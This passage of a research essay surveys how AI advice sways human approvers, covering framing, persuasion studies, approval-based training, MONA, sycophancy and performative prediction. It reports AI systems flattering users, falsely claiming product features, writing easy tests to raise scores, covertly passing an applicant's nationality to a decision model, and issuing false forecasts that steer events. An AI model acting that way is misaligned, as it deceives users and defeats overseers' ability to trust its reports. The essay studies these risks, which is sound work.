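Wording does not always matter much. *Targeting Support Using Job Seekers' Biases* (Crépon, Frot and Gaillac, 2026) reports a trial with 52,465 people looking for work through France's public employment service. Some of those who were pessimistic about their chances received an automated message encouraging them to search harder and aim for better-paid jobs. One wording gave the advice directly, another described what similar job seekers did, and a third pointed out a common job-search mistake.

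All three wordings led pessimistic job seekers to search for about 0.9 more hours a week, from an average of 12.1 hours among those who received no message. Crépon and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between the wordings and concluded that the content of advice matters much more than its presentation. Only a few thousand people answered the follow-up survey, so the trial could have missed small differences. Unlike the disease problem, the trial also didn't describe the same outcome to some people as a gain and to others as a loss.

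Tone made more difference in *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, an experiment in which people made a decision and an AI then recommended the option they had not chosen. People who had been right switched to the wrong answer 24.2% of the time when the AI presented itself neutrally and 32.3% of the time when it presented itself more warmly. People who had been wrong switched to the right answer 26.3% of the time with the neutral AI and 39.4% of the time with the warmer one.

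In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked 175 students to classify made-up tissue samples with help from an AI that was always wrong about one kind of sample. Students who had read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong misclassified 13% of samples of that kind while using it. Those who had read that 80% of its recommendations were correct misclassified 20%, and those who had read neither misclassified 29%. The difference between the two wordings was not statistically significant, so this experiment does not settle whether people trust an AI more when they read about its successes than about its errors.

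### Writing assistants and persuasive conversations

In the experiments above, people knew they were getting a recommendation. Sterling Williams-Ceci and Mor Naaman of Cornell University and their colleagues studied a less obvious kind of influence in two experiments. *Science Advances* published the work in March 2026, and Dolan (2026) describes it in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

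In one study, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised tests in education. Some had a writing assistant that suggested phrases of about 24 words as they typed, and the researchers had set it to favour the tests. On a five-point scale, their opinions ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's side than those of people who wrote without help. The shift occurred even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of its suggestions. Reading a list of the assistant's arguments before writing had a weaker effect.

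The other experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, fracking or genetically modified organisms. Those who used the assistant also moved towards its position, while those who wrote alone did not. About three-quarters of those who used it called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) had already found a similar shift among 1,506 people writing about social media.

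*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*) is the largest study of open persuasion by AI. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about a political issue. The researchers measured how far people's agreement with a position moved on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no such conversation.

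Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points, while models told to use facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Giving the models information about the individual user added less than one point. Talking with the model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written.

In some conversations, the model drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and a second model, trained on more than 56,000 earlier conversations, picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. With openly available models, this selection increased the shift in opinion by 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

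Other ways of making the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to rely on information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. But telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the false claims look more like a by-product of making many claims than the reason people changed their minds.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) then compared AI with skilled persuaders. AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than elite debaters, who had chosen the issues and could win up to £1,000. After practising against the AI, the debaters still trailed it by 4.1 points. The gap disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' message length and writing speed, so much of its advantage seems to come from how much it can write in a few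 minutes. AI was also more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at winning real donations to Save the Children.

Conversation with an AI does not always change what people do. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports an experiment with 572 people, some of whom discussed with ChatGPT or another person how much of a possible £97 prize to give to a malaria charity. Neither kind of conversation changed how much they decided to give. The result may differ from that of the Save the Children study because the AI there was trying to win donations, whereas here people were talking over a decision with an adviser. The experiments also differed in other ways.

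### How long the effects last and whether warnings help

In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with people a month after they had talked with GPT-4o and found that 36% to 42% of the original shift in opinion remained. Williams-Ceci and colleagues did not measure how long the writing assistant's influence lasted. Duration may matter little for an approver, though, because wording that gets someone to approve an irreversible plan only has to influence them until they click.

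Warnings have had mixed results. Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some people about the assistant's bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards, and neither warning reduced the shift. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about a mistaken belief they held on economic policy. A message that the model was biased against the person's political party reduced ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28%. Because ChatGPT was correcting errors, the warning made people less willing to accept the truth.

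Warnings worked better in Vicente and Matute's tissue task. In their next experiment, with 198 people, some read a warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. They misclassified about 17% of the samples the AI got wrong, compared with about 30% for people without the warning. After the researchers switched the AI off, the unwarned group still made the AI's characteristic mistake about twice as often as the warned group. In a third experiment, though, people who had read the warning made more errors than people who had never had the AI's help.

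The results may differ because the tissue task has a visible right answer. A person who distrusts the AI can look at the sample again and see which colour of cell is more common, but someone who distrusts a writing assistant on the death penalty has nothing comparable to look at. If that is right, warnings will help approvers mostly where they can check the advice themselves.

### Whether all advice is steering

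If no wording is neutral, one could argue that all advice is steering. An AI allowed only to give advice would then be acting on the world through its readers whatever it wrote, and a line between proposals and actions would have little point.

A driver steers a car by turning the wheel in response to where the car is heading. A bump in the road may also change the car's direction, but it doesn't steer the car because it doesn't respond to anything. We can test whether advice steers readers by asking whether the adviser would have used other words if readers reacted differently.

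Suppose a health ministry's reports always give the number of deaths, because that is what its statistics office records. This probably makes officials more willing to take risks. If psychologists discovered that it made them more cautious, the office would still report deaths, but a consultant who reports deaths because she wants the ministry to take risks would switch to lives saved. Only the consultant is using wording to steer the ministry, even if her report is sometimes identical to the office's.

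The distinction matters over many decisions, though it doesn't help an official who reads one of those reports and makes a bad decision. The office's habit biases decisions in the same direction each time, so the ministry can measure the effect and change the form. The consultant varies her wording from case to case to get what she wants, and if the ministry bans one phrase, she will look for another that works.

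With an AI, the same test applies to the process that produced the words. A language model may describe risks as losses simply because the text it learned from did. It may also change a document's framing when it summarises it, a problem that *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) examines. Both effects are unplanned. By contrast, the second model, which picked the most persuasive of 12 replies, would have picked different ones if people had responded differently. This kind of selection can also happen without anyone planning it, because training a model on people's approval can favour wordings that win agreement.

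Calling every wording steering raises another problem. Steering moves people away from where they would otherwise have gone, but nobody in the disease experiment made the choice without reading a description of it. We cannot say whether the 72% or the 22% shows what people really wanted. Perhaps many had no settled preference until they read the question.

This weakens the argument that all advice is steering. But if an official would approve a plan in one wording and refuse it in another, the approval is weak evidence that the official wants the plan. This could happen even if the official reads carefully, unlike Adler, and has no false information, unlike Conrad.

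### Informing, persuading and manipulating

Choosing words for their effect is often good. A doctor who tries several explanations until a patient understands is choosing words for their effect on the patient's beliefs. Whether this is good depends on which effect the doctor wants and how the words produce it.

An adviser who informs wants the reader to understand the facts, and has succeeded even if the reader then picks an option the adviser dislikes. An adviser who persuades wants the reader to adopt a particular belief or make a particular choice, and gives reasons the reader can examine. An adviser who manipulates wants the same thing but gets it without relying on good reasons, for instance by hiding a relevant fact or exploiting a known weakness in people's judgment. People disagree about where manipulation begins, but these descriptions cover the clear cases.

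The sentence "400 people will die" could serve any of these purposes. In Austin's terms, the illocutionary act may be stating a fact in every case. A reviewer who sees only the sentence cannot tell which purpose it serves, and has to look at why the adviser used it and what the adviser left out.

The writing assistant's influence survived an explicit warning, which is a problem for the view that manipulation stops working once its target knows about it. A better test of manipulation may be whether people would object to the way they were influenced. Naaman called the assistant's influence "the subtlest of manipulations", and the experiment partly supports him. The suggestions contained arguments that readers could weigh, but a list of the assistant's arguments had less effect. Something besides the arguments must therefore have moved people who wrote with the assistant, and most of them did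 not notice.

The political conversations look more like persuasion, because the models mainly offered facts. But in the conversations designed for maximum persuasion, the models made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and nearly 30% of these were inaccurate. A typical conversation in these experiments lasted nine minutes, which was too short for anyone to check every claim. An adviser can make persuasion less open without hiding anything, by giving more reasons than the reader can check.

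### Showing both wordings, using frequencies and asking again

The obvious remedy for framing is to describe each option both ways. DeKay's results suggest that giving both numbers removes more than half of the usual effect. But each of his descriptions used only one vocabulary, either "saved" and "not saved" or "die" and "do not die". An adviser could use both and give every reader the same text, so that no reader gets only the gains or only the losses. One wording would still come first, and the adviser would still decide which programmes to include.

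Another suggestion is to replace percentages with frequencies, such as "2 of 5", which many people find easier to understand. This does not seem to reduce the framing effect. In *Replication Rate, Framing, and Format Affect Attitudes and Decisions about Science Claims*, people chose between two drugs after reading how often scientists had replicated a finding. With a replication rate of 43%, the share choosing one of the drugs was 80% under the positive wording and 43% under the negative wording. With a rate of "2 of 5", the shares were 81% and 46%. The disease problem also describes the certain programme with a count of people, and the effect still occurs.

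If a reader questions an AI's advice by asking for it again in different words, the new wording can itself change what the AI recommends. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models 240 decision scenarios, such as whether to accept a treatment or make an investment. They stated the same odds either as a chance of success or as a chance of not succeeding, and the models had to answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain".

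The answer changed in 32.4% of cases, but it switched between "yes" and "no" in only 0.6%. In the most common change, a model was uncertain when it read about the chance of success and said "no" when it read about the chance of failure. A worried person who asks about the chance of failure is therefore more likely to get a firm refusal, which may feel like independent confirmation of the worry.

Asking twice can still help if the reader uses both wordings and compares the answers. If the answers differ, the advice depends on something that should not matter and the reader knows to be careful, though matching answers may still be wrong. Developers can also reduce the effect of wording. When Zhang and colleagues put the probability into a standard form in a smaller test, the share of changed answers fell from 34.2% to 6.7%.

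Supplying more information alone is less reliable. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), models could open up to four cards with further facts before choosing between a safe option and a gamble, but the framing effect remained in most of them. Students who opened more than one card showed no clear effect, while those who opened one or none showed a gap of 19 points. But the students chose how many cards to open, so those who opened more may have been more careful people who were less sensitive to wording anyway.

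These remedies work best against unplanned effects, because a system that selects for effect can adapt to correction in a way that a habit of wording does not. If it has to show gains and losses together, it can change the order, and if the order is random, it can change which facts it mentions. An institution can limit this with a fixed form that has blanks for the numbers, much like the fixed way Karnofsky's planner prints plans. The system then can't choose its phrasing, but it still chooses what goes into the blanks. If it leaves out a third programme that would have saved 500 people, the official will see two accurate and evenly worded options and have no reason to ask about another.

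## Plans selected because people approve of them

If an official reads a hundred plans and keeps the one she likes best, she has selected a plan for its effect on her, even if nobody who wrote the plans was thinking about her. She may have liked it partly for reasons unrelated to how well it would work. Perhaps it was short, praised her department, or described the risks in wording that makes people more willing to take them.

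Developers do something similar when they train a model on people's ratings. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a program called a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer. The model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Whatever raises the scores becomes more common, including qualities that make an answer more appealing without making it better. The model can therefore become more persuasive without anyone intending it.

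### How much of a plan's appeal is merit

Suppose every plan has a true value, which nobody can observe, and an appeal, which determines whether people approve it. A plan's appeal is its value plus an error. Value and error are independent and follow normal (bell-shaped) curves centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 1 for value and 2 for error. Better plans are more appealing on average, but appeal depends more on the error than on the value.

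The most appealing of 10 plans has an expected appeal of 3.4, of which 0.7 is value and 2.7 is error. The most appealing of 1,000 has an expected appeal of 7.2, of which 1.4 is value and 5.8 is error. Searching 100 times as many plans therefore roughly doubles both the value and the error of the winner. An approver who treats appeal as a measure of value would expect the winner of the larger search to be worth 7.2, when on average it is worth 1.4. Someone who could see the true values would have found a plan worth about 3.2 among the same 1,000.

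Value makes up one-fifth of the appeal in both cases. Extremes on a normal curve are very rare, so a plan with high appeal probably got it from the likeliest combination of value and error. Dividing the value and the error by their standard deviations, squaring the results and adding them gives a total that is lower for likelier combinations. For an appeal of 5, the total is 25 if all of it is value and 6.25 if all of it is error. The lowest possible total is 5, from a value of 1 and an error of 4. Value and error share the appeal in proportion to their variances (the squares of their standard deviations), which are 1 and 4, so value gets one part in five.

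Better judgment helps more than a longer search. If the approver halved the standard deviation of the error, value would make up half of the appeal, and the most appealing of 1,000 plans would have an expected value of 2.3. With the original errors, the approver would have to search several million plans to do as well.

Selection also has less effect when the options are similar. In the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, picking the most persuasive reply helped openly available models much more than models with their developers' own conversational training, which gained only about 0.6 points. The researchers suggest that the second group gained less because its replies were more alike.

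### When a few errors are enormous

On the normal curve above, an error of 10 or more occurs about once in 3.5 million plans. Other distributions have "heavy tails", meaning that extreme values are much more common. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied what this does to selection. (Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it.)

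They proved that if errors are independent of value and have sufficiently heavier tails, then as the required appeal increases, the plans that pass eventually become no better on average than a plan picked at random. This happens because enormous appeal is much more likely to come from an enormous error than from high value. If the errors have light enough tails and value has no upper limit, the expected value of the plans that pass keeps growing instead.

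A small change to the example has a similar effect. Suppose one plan in 1,000 contains something that adds 100 to its appeal, whatever the rest of the plan is. A search through 10 plans has a 1% chance of including such a plan, and a search through 1,000 has a 63% chance. When such a plan is included, it always wins, although its value is close to zero on average. The expected value of the longer search's winner is now about 0.6, slightly lower than that of the shorter search's winner.

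Kwa and colleagues also examined two open reward models and found that their scores looked light-tailed. They warn that future reward models may differ, and that errors are probably not independent of value in practice.

### Siren worlds

The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong described an extreme version of this problem. In his thought experiment, an evil superintelligent AI can only design future worlds and show them to people, along with accurate instructions for creating them. But the AI chooses which world to show, so it shows a "siren world", which seems irresistible to anyone who inspects it but hides terrible suffering where they will not look.

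Armstrong then considered the same problem without an AI designer. Siren worlds are among the possible worlds whether or not anyone designs them, so a search of all possible worlds for the one people like best could find one. He also described "marketing worlds", which hide nothing evil but devote everything to impressing the inspectors. A world of happy people would probably score lower than a marketing world, because happy people do not spend all their time showing that they are happy.

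Good worlds may outnumber siren worlds, since hiding suffering takes extra work. That would help someone who picked at random from the worlds that pass inspection, but a search for the highest score picks the world that looks best to the inspector.

Armstrong therefore recommended searching less, for instance by taking the first acceptable world. This works well in the example with the rare trick. An approver who accepts the first plan with an appeal above 2.2 gets an average value of about 0.7 and ends up with a trick plan less than 1% of the time. But it works only if the plans arrive more or less at random, because a planner trying to win approval might offer the trick plan first.

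Charlie Steiner, another AI safety researcher, argued that even an honest AI might not avoid the problem. True statements in the right order can convince people of many things, and if developers keep whichever version of the AI people find most convincing, this can happen without the AI trying to manipulate anyone. People can also sincerely want something they will regret, as King Midas did when he wished for everything he touched to turn to gold. And they might approve a plan that includes a step such as "learn more, then use this procedure to decide what to do next" without seeing where the procedure leads.

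Steiner argues that such a plan can be bad even if people honestly approved it, because approval is only one piece of evidence about what they value. Other evidence includes how they behave, what they conclude after reflection and whether they still approve later. These usually agree with approval, but strong selection for approval at one moment can favour plans that the other evidence counts against. Steiner admitted that no group in AI safety plans to solve deception and then just maximise approval.

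### An agent that does what people would approve of

Others have seen approval as a promising basis for safe AI. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* reproduces a 2014 essay in which the AI researcher Paul Christiano imagined an agent, Arthur, and his overseer, Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action after considering it at length, and takes the one with the highest expected rating. Hugh does not have to rate every action, so he can oversee many such agents.

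Christiano thought that mistakes in this design would do less harm than mistakes in an agent's goals. An agent with the wrong goal has a reason to hide the problem from its designers. If Hugh rates carelessly, the way many users of coding agents approve commands, Arthur just does mediocre work. But Arthur only does things that look good to both of them, so the less able of the two limits its decisions. Christiano hoped to loosen this limit by having Arthur predict what Hugh would say if he had hours to think, powerful computers and many assistants.

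Hugh might still rate an action highly because he misunderstands it. *In defense of maximization*, another Christiano essay on Arbital, accepts that the highest-rated action could be one he is especially likely to misunderstand, or could come with an argument that exploits his weaknesses. In an extreme case, just displaying the action could take over his computer.

Christiano replied that Hugh rates actions rather than everything that might follow from them, which leaves fewer ways to go wrong. Hugh can have other AI systems of similar ability look for misunderstandings and argue against a proposal, and have slightly weaker ones check the rating process beforehand. Hugh's approval could also guide Arthur's internal steps. Arthur would then not look for ways to fool Hugh, because Hugh would not approve of it. Christiano thought these measures might well be enough, though he would have been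 more comfortable with a system that did not use its ingenuity to exploit its users.

If other AI systems helped Hugh rate actions, his ratings would contain less error, which makes a large difference in the example above. But Arthur would then be selecting for actions that both Hugh and the helpers wrongly approve, so any errors they share would remain. Making Arthur's internal steps follow Hugh's approval is more ambitious, because it would stop Arthur from searching for those errors instead of just making them rarer.

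Steve Byrnes, who had earlier proposed restricting AI to a screen, returned to this idea in 2026. He does not think the training methods Christiano developed for it would produce very powerful AI, but he wanted to preserve the idea. An agent that wants a high rating from Hugh tomorrow may find that deceiving him is the best way to get it. If the agent instead judges each plan by what Hugh thinks of it today, it will reject the plan to deceive him, because Hugh does not want to be deceived.

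Byrnes cites human pride as evidence that a capable mind can work this way. Someone who is proud of being honest, because a person they admire values honesty, will not want to win that person's praise with a lie, even one certain to succeed. But no human could review the billions of plans an AI might consider, so the AI would need a learned imitation of Hugh, which might come to differ from him. Even a perfect imitation could not judge a scientific idea that Hugh does not understand. Byrnes wrote that he did not know whether these problems could be solved.

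### Judging one step or waiting for results

Developers also have to decide when a model earns its reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model learns to maximise the sum of its present and future rewards, so it can learn to do something now that makes a later reward easier to get. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes removing that incentive. Under its method, each step earns only its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later, regardless of what happens afterwards.

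In one experiment on MONA, a model wrote tests for a computer program and then wrote the program. It earned points for correct tests, and later for code that passed them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that easy and thorough tests both earn 1 point, but the code then earns 1 point with easy tests and half a point with thorough ones. Ordinary training favours easy tests by 2 points to 1.5. Under MONA, both kinds of test earn 1 point, so training does not favour easy ones. In the experiment, ordinary training did produce easy tests and high scores, but the programs were worse than those from MONA.

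In another experiment, a model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loans using only the rewritten text. The researchers had set up the data so that nationality predicted the right answer. With ordinary training, but not with MONA, the model learned to still reveal nationality through the tone of the rewritten text, describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one.

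An advice-only AI trained with MONA gains nothing by reassuring its approvers in March so that they trust it in June, but it still gains by making the March plan look better than it is. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot prevent a single flattering answer. MONA also rules out learning plans that are excellent for reasons no overseer can see, like the move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled experts until after the game.

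MONA also fails if the overseer bases approval on results. When the researchers scored each loan summary by the decision that a separate, fixed model made from it, the model writing the summaries learned to pass the applicant's nationality to the model making the decisions. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) describes a similar difficulty in science. Approving experiments because they produce statistically significant results encourages false discoveries, but approving them only for following a preregistered plan may be too restrictive to allow any discoveries.

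There is also a good argument for waiting for results. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants on ratings from simulated customers. When customers rated the conversation as soon as it ended, their satisfaction rose during training but their actual benefit fell, until on average they would have done better to buy nothing. One assistant falsely claimed that two products had the 8K resolution a customer wanted. When customers learned how their purchase would turn out before rating the conversation, satisfaction and benefit rose together.

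The two papers recommend opposite things because they address different risks, since immediate ratings reward overselling and ratings based on results reward interfering with those results. Waiting for results makes sense for the shopping assistant because another program simulated the outcome without using the assistant's sales talk, so the assistant could not distort it. Waiting makes less sense for a planner that helps produce the figures people will later use to judge its plans.

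### What training on ratings has done to chatbots

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its ChatGPT models, and the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Such excessive agreement and flattery is called sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used in training. OpenAI thought this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

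Before the launch, some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. But the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it. Within days, the company began withdrawing it. Users' approval had influenced both the training and the decision to launch.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on ratings makes a model more sycophantic. For each question in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Openly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

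The researchers then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of replies grew, sycophancy became more common on questions where the reward model favoured agreement and less common on the others, where selection made the answers more truthful. Their theory also implies that selection changes little when a model almost always answers the same way, because selection can only favour replies the model already produces.

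Shapira and colleagues suggest that people might rate agreement highly because they prefer the kinder answer or because they share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes matter, ratings should be more biased when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, as with a thumbs-up button, though this is only a conjecture.

People can also prefer advice that makes them behave worse. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, some read advice about an imagined conflict in which other people had judged the user to be wrong, and others discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI. Sycophantic advice made participants surer that they were right and reduced their willingness to repair the relationship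 by 28% in the imagined conflicts and 10% in the real ones. Yet participants rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality and trusted the AI more.

Training on ratings can also make a model more convincing without making it more correct. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues tested a shopping assistant before and after training it on customer satisfaction. When the assistant had been told that a product lacked the feature a customer wanted, it claimed that the product had it 12% of the time before training and 68% afterwards. When it had no information about the feature, the figure rose from 21% to 85%. Separate questions about the model's beliefs suggested that they were almost as accurate as before, but that it had stopped reporting them. The models were small, dated from 2023 and 2024, and were rewarded only for satisfaction, so the effect should be smaller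 in commercial models.

*Confidently Deceptive* (2026) found a similar gap between belief and assertion. The beliefs a model reported hardly changed after it was trained on preferences. But among questions it answered deceptively both before and after training, the share of strongly committed answers rose from 5% to 40% in one question set and from 8% to 37% in another.

Competition for an audience can have the same effect. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models on the sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts that a simulated audience preferred. Human readers also preferred one trained model's sales pitches 56% of the time. Harmful content increased in nine of ten comparisons, even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. Many of the increases were small in absolute terms. Misrepresentation in the same model's sales pitches, for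 example, rose from 2.3% to 2.6%. Disinformation in social media posts rose from 1.7% to 4.8% for one model but fell for the other.

Sycophancy has sources other than human approval. Researchers have disagreed about its origin since at least 2022, when one team found that models already agreed with users before any training on human feedback. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 versions of openly available models from different stages of training. Models trained only to predict text already deferred to claims in a question, and they deferred more to a professor than to an unreliable source. But they mostly kept their answer when a user simply objected, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," while every model with further training changed its answer more often.

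Some of those models had been trained to imitate example answers but not yet trained on preferences, so this behaviour does not require ratings either. But people had written or chosen many of the examples, and they may have chosen answers they liked.

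## A forecast that changes what it forecasts

Developers could avoid training an AI on people's approval by having it forecast events and scoring each forecast against what happens. Flattering readers would then not improve its score. But people act on forecasts, and their actions can change the events that decide the score. If depositors read that their bank will probably fail, many may withdraw their money, and the bank may fail because of the withdrawals.

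Machine-learning researchers call such a forecast "performative", but not in Austin's sense. In his terms, the bank's failure is a perlocutionary effect, because it depends on depositors believing the forecast and acting on it.

Sociologists of economics use the word in a third way, which *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) traces to Michel Callon and Donald MacKenzie. MacKenzie distinguished between models that people merely use, models that change people's behaviour, and models that make the world more like the model. His best-known example is a formula for pricing options, which became more accurate as traders began to rely on it. The machine-learning term also covers forecasts that make themselves less accurate.

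### From bank runs to machine learning

The sociologist Robert K. Merton made the bank run the standard example in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). In his parable, set in 1932, the Last National Bank is solvent when a rumour spreads that it is not. Depositors queue to withdraw their savings, and their withdrawals make the rumour true within two days. Merton contrasted this with astronomy, where predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit. He also noted the opposite case, a "suicidal prophecy" that leads people to prevent what it predicts.

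In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, Biggs (2011) adds that the people involved usually misunderstand what happened. The depositors conclude that the bank was insolvent all along. To check this, one has to ask whether the bank would have survived if they had believed otherwise.

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives medical examples of both kinds. If a program predicts that a patient will die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies. If a program predicts that a patient will soon return to hospital, staff may arrange extra care that keeps the patient at home. Judged only by what happened, the first prediction looks right and the second looks wrong, although the second did more good.

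The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this problem made economic forecasting impossible, since any forecast with enough authority would change the economy. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes how Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, replied in 1954. Their argument uses what is now often called a reaction function, which gives the outcome that would follow each possible forecast. A fixed point of this function is a forecast that is still correct after people react to it.

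Simon, Grunberg and Modigliani showed that a fixed point always exists if the reaction function is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. For a single probability, the proof can be drawn in a square with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side. The reaction function is an unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge, so it must touch the diagonal where forecast and outcome are equal.

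If the outcome does jump, there may be no correct forecast. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) imagine a government that imposes social distancing whenever the forecast probability of a large Covid-19 outbreak is above one half. In their simplified example, distancing always prevents the outbreak, and without it the outbreak always happens. A forecast above one half therefore leads to no outbreak, while a forecast of one half or less leads to one.

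The problem had little influence on machine learning until Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues gave it a mathematical framework in *Performative Prediction* (2020). In their example, a bank's model predicts that a borrower is likely to default, so the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. They distinguished two goals a developer might have, which can lead to different models. A stable model is a kind of fixed point, the most accurate model for the data that its own use produces. An optimal model has the lowest error of all models when each is judged on the data that its own use produces.

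### A worked example with a bank

Suppose a newspaper's AI publishes a probability p that a certain bank will fail this year. The bank has a 10% chance of failing if the AI publishes 0, and each percentage point in the forecast scares off enough depositors to raise that chance by 0.6 points. After publication, the true probability is 0.1 + 0.6p.

The fixed point satisfies p = 0.1 + 0.6p, so p = 0.25. If the AI publishes 25%, the bank has a 25% chance of failing, but any other forecast will be wrong once people have read it.

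The newspaper scores the AI by squared error, the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, with failure counted as 1 and survival as 0. Lower scores are better. This is a proper scoring rule, which means forecasters who cannot influence the event get the best expected score by reporting the true probability. If the bank had a 25% chance of failing whatever the AI published, a forecast of 0.25 would have an expected squared error of 0.1875, and a forecast of 0 would do worse, at 0.25.

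The figures change once depositors react to the forecast. Boeken and colleagues explain that the expected squared error has two parts: the squared gap between the forecast and the true probability, and a part that comes from the event's unpredictability, which is greatest when the true probability is one half.

| Forecast | True probability | Error from inaccuracy | Error from unpredictability | Expected squared error |
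|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

A forecast of 0% is false, because the bank still has a 10% chance of failing, but it has the lowest expected error of any forecast. Its inaccuracy adds a little to the expected error, but it reduces that error much more by making the bank's survival easier to predict. So a rule that normally rewards honesty rewards a false forecast that also changes events.

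The false forecast makes the bank safer here, but the score doesn't depend on whether failure is good or bad. Suppose a weaker bank has a failure probability of 0.3 + 0.6p. Its fixed point is 0.75, again with an expected error of 0.1875. A forecast of 1 has an expected error of only 0.1, and it raises the chance of failure from 75% to 90%. The AI gets the same reward for this false alarm as for false reassurance about the other bank.

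Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways of lowering the error, learning and steering. Suppose the AI has been publishing 0.25 for the first bank and switches to 0. If depositors behaved as before, its expected error would rise from 0.1875 to 0.25, so in terms of learning the switch is a mistake. But the switch changes depositors' behaviour, which lowers the error to 0.1, so the whole gain comes from steering.

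This gain depends on how many people the forecast reaches. A traffic service can change the traffic by predicting it if it has millions of users, but not if it has a few hundred. If hardly anyone read the newspaper, the 0.6 in the bank example might be 0.001, and the AI would have almost nothing to gain from a false forecast.

An AI's forecasts can steer outcomes without the AI wanting anything. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) describes several ways this can happen, including a program that compares possible forecasts by their expected score and competition that favours some models over others. For instance, if a newspaper tries ten AIs and keeps the one with the best record, it may keep one whose forecasts steer its readers, even though nobody trained it to do so. A model trained only on historical data, which its forecasts could not affect, might also start to steer outcomes once it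 is in use, depending on how it generalises.

### How general the problem is

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, showed that proper scoring rules can reward manipulation in forecasts of yes-or-no events. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, proved more generally that for every strictly proper rule, there are situations with exactly one fixed point in which some other forecast scores better. They also showed that such situations are typical. If a smooth reaction function is picked at random, then under fairly mild assumptions the best-scoring forecast has zero probability of being a fixed point, leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

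The bank example shows why. If the AI lowers its forecast from 0.25 to 0.24, the true probability falls to 0.244. This error of 0.004 adds 0.000016 to the expected squared error. But the bank's fate also becomes slightly easier to predict, which reduces the expected squared error by about 0.003, nearly 200 times as much. Near a fixed point, a small lie adds almost nothing to the expected error, while even a small influence on events reduces it noticeably. The exceptions are coincidences, such as a fixed point at exactly one half, where the event is as unpredictable as it can be and a small shift makes almost no difference.

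Oesterheld and colleagues derive a limit on how far the best-scoring forecast can be from the true probability. For a yes-or-no event scored by squared error, the limit is half the slope of the reaction function. The bank's slope is 0.6, so the limit is 0.3, and the actual error is 0.1. In the researchers' simulations, errors of more than five to ten percentage points were common, but the simulations used simple, artificial reaction functions, so they are weak evidence of how far off a real forecaster would be.

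### Changing the score

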